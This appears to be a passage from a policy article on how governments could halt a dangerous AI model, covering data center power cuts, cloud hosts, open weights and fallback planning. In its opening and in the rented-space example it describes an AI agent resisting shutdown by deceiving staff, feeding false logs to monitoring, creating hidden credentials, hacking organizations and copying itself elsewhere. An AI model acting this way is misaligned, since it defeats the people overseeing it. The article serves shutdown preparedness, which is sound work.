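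These four failures could happen together, because a capable system could try to cause all of them by deceiving or pressuring the staff who might order a shutdown, falsifying what they see, or breaking into the computers that would carry out the order. A sensible precaution would be for officials to deliver an order by phone or in person and confirm the result without relying on any system the model could reach.

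### A licensed model in rented space

Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderately dangerous system running in an identifiable location. They do not base their case on a threat to civilization, because officials facing one might quickly disregard legal obstacles.

In their example, a developer licenses a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a colocation data center, which rents space and power to many tenants. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do.

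The first three levels fail in turn. The firm's monitoring shows nothing because the agent supplies it with false logs. Nobody can cancel all the agent's credentials, because it has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account and no complete list exists. The developer can't shut the agent down either, because its license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the machines.

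Developers sometimes give up that control, as Anthropic did with the copies of Claude on national security systems, but in that case the customer was a government department that could switch the model off itself.

A federal order to the developer would therefore achieve little in the Brown example. The developer could explain how the original model works and perhaps stop supplying updates, but the agent would keep running. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help, because a mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to be covered and the data center only rents out space.

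Investigators would probably have to find the machines by working backward from a victim. A hospital might notice an intruder and call the FBI or CISA, whose staff would have to trace the connection to a data center and ask the operator which customer it came from. This could take days, especially if the agent was connecting through other organizations' computers.

The quickest next step would be to call the firm, which has good reason to stop an agent that is committing crimes in its name. But the firm's logs look clean, so it might not believe the caller. The data center operator would then have to choose between the government's word and its customer's. A court order would settle the matter, and a judge can sometimes issue one within a day. After several weeks of undetected hacking, one more day might be tolerable if the agent did not notice the investigation and move elsewhere.

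Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Their whole analysis is therefore limited to systems that are dangerous enough to justify a power cut but cannot move that quickly, which may be a fairly narrow group.

### Cutting the power

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut electricity could fail, including trouble locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

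Data centers have batteries and generators so that a power failure does not interrupt their customers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other states, has described three large transfers to backup power, including about 1,500 megawatts on July 10, 2024, and about the same amount on February 17, 2025. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, examined the 2024 event in its *Incident Review*. The data centers' owners confirmed that they had switched to their own backup systems in response to a disturbance.

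The largest event came on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centers using about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of demand on PJM's system at the time, switched to backup power.

These data centers left the grid automatically while nobody was trying to shut them down, so the events do not show how long a data center could keep running if someone deliberately cut its grid power. That would depend on its fuel, and an operator determined to keep running could order more.

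The sudden loss of demand in the July 2026 event also raised voltage and frequency on the grid, and the voltage disturbance pushed a second group of data centers onto backup power. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, without significant effects on reliability. Officials who wanted to cut off a cluster of large data centers would still need to involve the grid operator beforehand.

Some data centers will have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt site that Amazon is developing in West Texas with its own gas-fired power. Microsoft and Chevron are developing another off-grid site 30 miles away, with a capacity of about 2 gigawatts. To cut the power at these sites, officials would have to get the operator to shut it off or stop the gas supply.

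The law is a further obstacle. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site or account for the possibility that autonomous activity in a computing facility could affect people thousands of miles away.

Governments have started to write emergency rules for data centers, mainly to deal with electricity shortages. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2025 that Texas was working out when and how power could be cut to data centers under a new state law. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a federal emergency order in October 2026 allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup power if needed. Backup power relieves the grid but keeps the computers running, so such an order would not halt a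 model.

A power cut could also affect every tenant in the building, and investigators could lose whatever the machines held in memory. The agent might start again when the power came back unless somebody had disabled its software.

Colgan and colleagues call the grid "at best a weak backstop" and see the courts as the realistic route if companies do not act voluntarily. A utility controls only the line into the building. The operator also controls the batteries and generators, and can often cut off one tenant without affecting the others. A judge can order the operator to use that control. The main drawback is delay. Heatmap News notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere before the disconnection was complete.

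### What hosts can see and do

Colocation and cloud companies are both hosts, but they know different things. A colocation company knows who rents its space and how much electricity they use, but the tenant often owns the machines. A cloud company owns the machines and rents out their computing power.

GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that cloud companies already measure how much computing power each customer uses, because they bill for it. They can restrict or shut off that power at any stage. They can probably tell from the pattern of use whether a customer is training a large model or running one. They would find it much harder to tell which model it is or what it is doing, because they don't normally look at customers' data.

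A cloud company could cut off a named customer quickly, but it might not be able to tell whether a particular model was running on its machines. If an order named only the model, each company might have to search thousands of accounts. Officials would get faster results if they could give the companies an account name or network address.

The large cloud companies' standard contracts prohibit hacking and let them suspend an account that threatens other people's security. In the Brown example, a cloud company would probably have had grounds to act once somebody had convinced it of the danger. But a frontier developer can negotiate its own terms, and the cloud company may have a financial interest in the developer, as Amazon has in Anthropic. A cloud company that wrongly cut off such a developer might lose the customer and be sued for large damages. It might prefer a binding order to an informal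 request, because the order would give it a legal defense.

Most proposed duties for hosts concern knowing who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require customer checks so that it could identify dangerous work earlier and respond more precisely. Banks already run similar checks to detect money laundering.

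In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies disclose their foreign customers' names and IP addresses and report suspicious activity, according to Fortune (2024). The reports would also have covered foreign customers' AI training runs, including their start and end dates and expected computing power, according to Lawfare. The rule would have let the government make a cloud company close the account of a malicious hacker, or of a customer in a country with a history of sponsoring hacking. A House bill from Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey Democrat, would require cloud companies to determine whether certain foreign entities are using American data centers to train AI models.

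Neither the 2024 rule nor Gottheimer's bill would cover the firm in the Brown example if it were American. Both also focus on training, while a halt would mostly affect models that are already running. Requiring hosts to record which customers run frontier models and in which buildings, and to keep someone on call who could carry out an order at night, would be more useful.

Such a record would raise privacy concerns if hosts had to read their customers' data to compile it. Customers could instead declare which frontier models they run, and hosts could compare the declarations with the usage data they already collect. This would not catch a customer who lied about a small system, but it would give officials an initial list of who runs the models.

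### Published and stolen weights

A developer cannot recall weights it has published, even if ordered to. Anyone can copy the files, and the developer has neither a complete list of the copies nor remote access to them. Taking down the download page would slow the spread of new copies but would not affect existing ones. Withdrawing the license might deter a bank from using the model, but it probably would not deter a criminal.

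RAND adds that people can use open models without being monitored and modify them with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect. If somebody steals a closed model's weights, the developer has much the same difficulty detecting problems, though it may have a record of the theft.

The largest open models need expensive specialized chips, which many users rent. If the government ordered American hosts to stop running an open model, the model would become harder and more expensive to use. But the order would not affect hosts abroad or people with their own chips, and a host might not recognize a copy that a customer had altered and renamed.

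Open models also limit what officials can achieve by halting a closed one. If officials halt a model because people could misuse it for hacking, the benefit lasts only until an open model has similar capabilities. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix software flaws.

The progress of open models matters less after a loss of control, because the halt is then meant to stop a particular system that is causing harm. The later release of an equally capable open model would not undo the halt.

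Open models can also help during an emergency, as one did when Hugging Face analyzed the July attack. A hospital or utility could keep an open model ready in case an order took its usual model offline.

### Who would lose service?

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on December 3, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and think the stakes are higher now. An AI model failure at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water.

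Halting one frontier model would not necessarily cause failures like these, because much of the AI in a control room is probably specialized software, such as demand forecasting programs, that would keep working. The most exposed services are those that send every request to a frontier model over the internet, such as coding tools, customer service agents and legal software like Legion's. Security teams would also lose a tool for finding flaws, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

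However, utilities may be becoming more exposed. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a New York audit of utilities' use of AI found risk in a "growing dependency". Pendleton and colleagues add that data centers in turn depend on power, water and telecommunications. An official who shut down a data center to protect the grid could also disable tools that the local utility was using to manage the grid.

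The federal government would want to protect the AI services it uses. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in June the Defense Department called an xAI data center powered by a gas plant critical to national security. The department revealed that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. The Pentagon might well oppose an order to shut down such a site, or ask for an exemption for its own copies of the model.

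### Falling back to an older model

In June, most of Anthropic's users could switch to an older Claude model. Switching is harder for a business that has given an agent a complicated job. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule operations, and an order takes the agent's model offline at 5pm.

The hospital first needs access to another model that the order does not cover. An earlier model from the same developer may be enough, as it was in June, but not if a host has closed the developer's whole account. A model from another developer, running at another host, would be safer. The hospital would need to sign a contract and complete a security review beforehand.

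The hospital also needs to have tested the replacement. The older model may misread instructions that staff wrote for the newer one, or lose track of a schedule with hundreds of constraints. The hospital won't know which mistakes to expect if it has never tried the older model on last month's bookings.

The agent may also have left work unfinished. For example, it may have canceled a patient's operation without booking the new date, so somebody has to compare its records with the actual schedule before the replacement starts. The hospital should also cancel the old agent's passwords, because programs it launched earlier may still be running.

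The older model that replaces the halted one needs enough computing power, because thousands of other customers may switch to it the same evening. Its developer can load it onto the servers that the halt has freed, but service may be slow until it does.

If none of this works, people have to do the scheduling by hand. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human workers, leaving people with fewer chances to step in or reverse course. A hospital that no longer employs schedulers could not rehire them quickly. To prepare for this, a hospital could keep a few staff in practice and run a drill every few months, much as hospitals already test their backup generators.

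Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version. But a developer cannot test a hospital's schedule or retrain its staff. CISA could help by identifying the hospitals and utilities that rely most on a single model and running drills with them.

Advance notice would reduce the damage. If the danger comes from people misusing a model, officials may be able to give hospitals a few hours to switch while the developer blocks the suspicious accounts. If the model itself is the danger, a warning to its users could also reach the agents working in their systems, so hospitals might get no warning.
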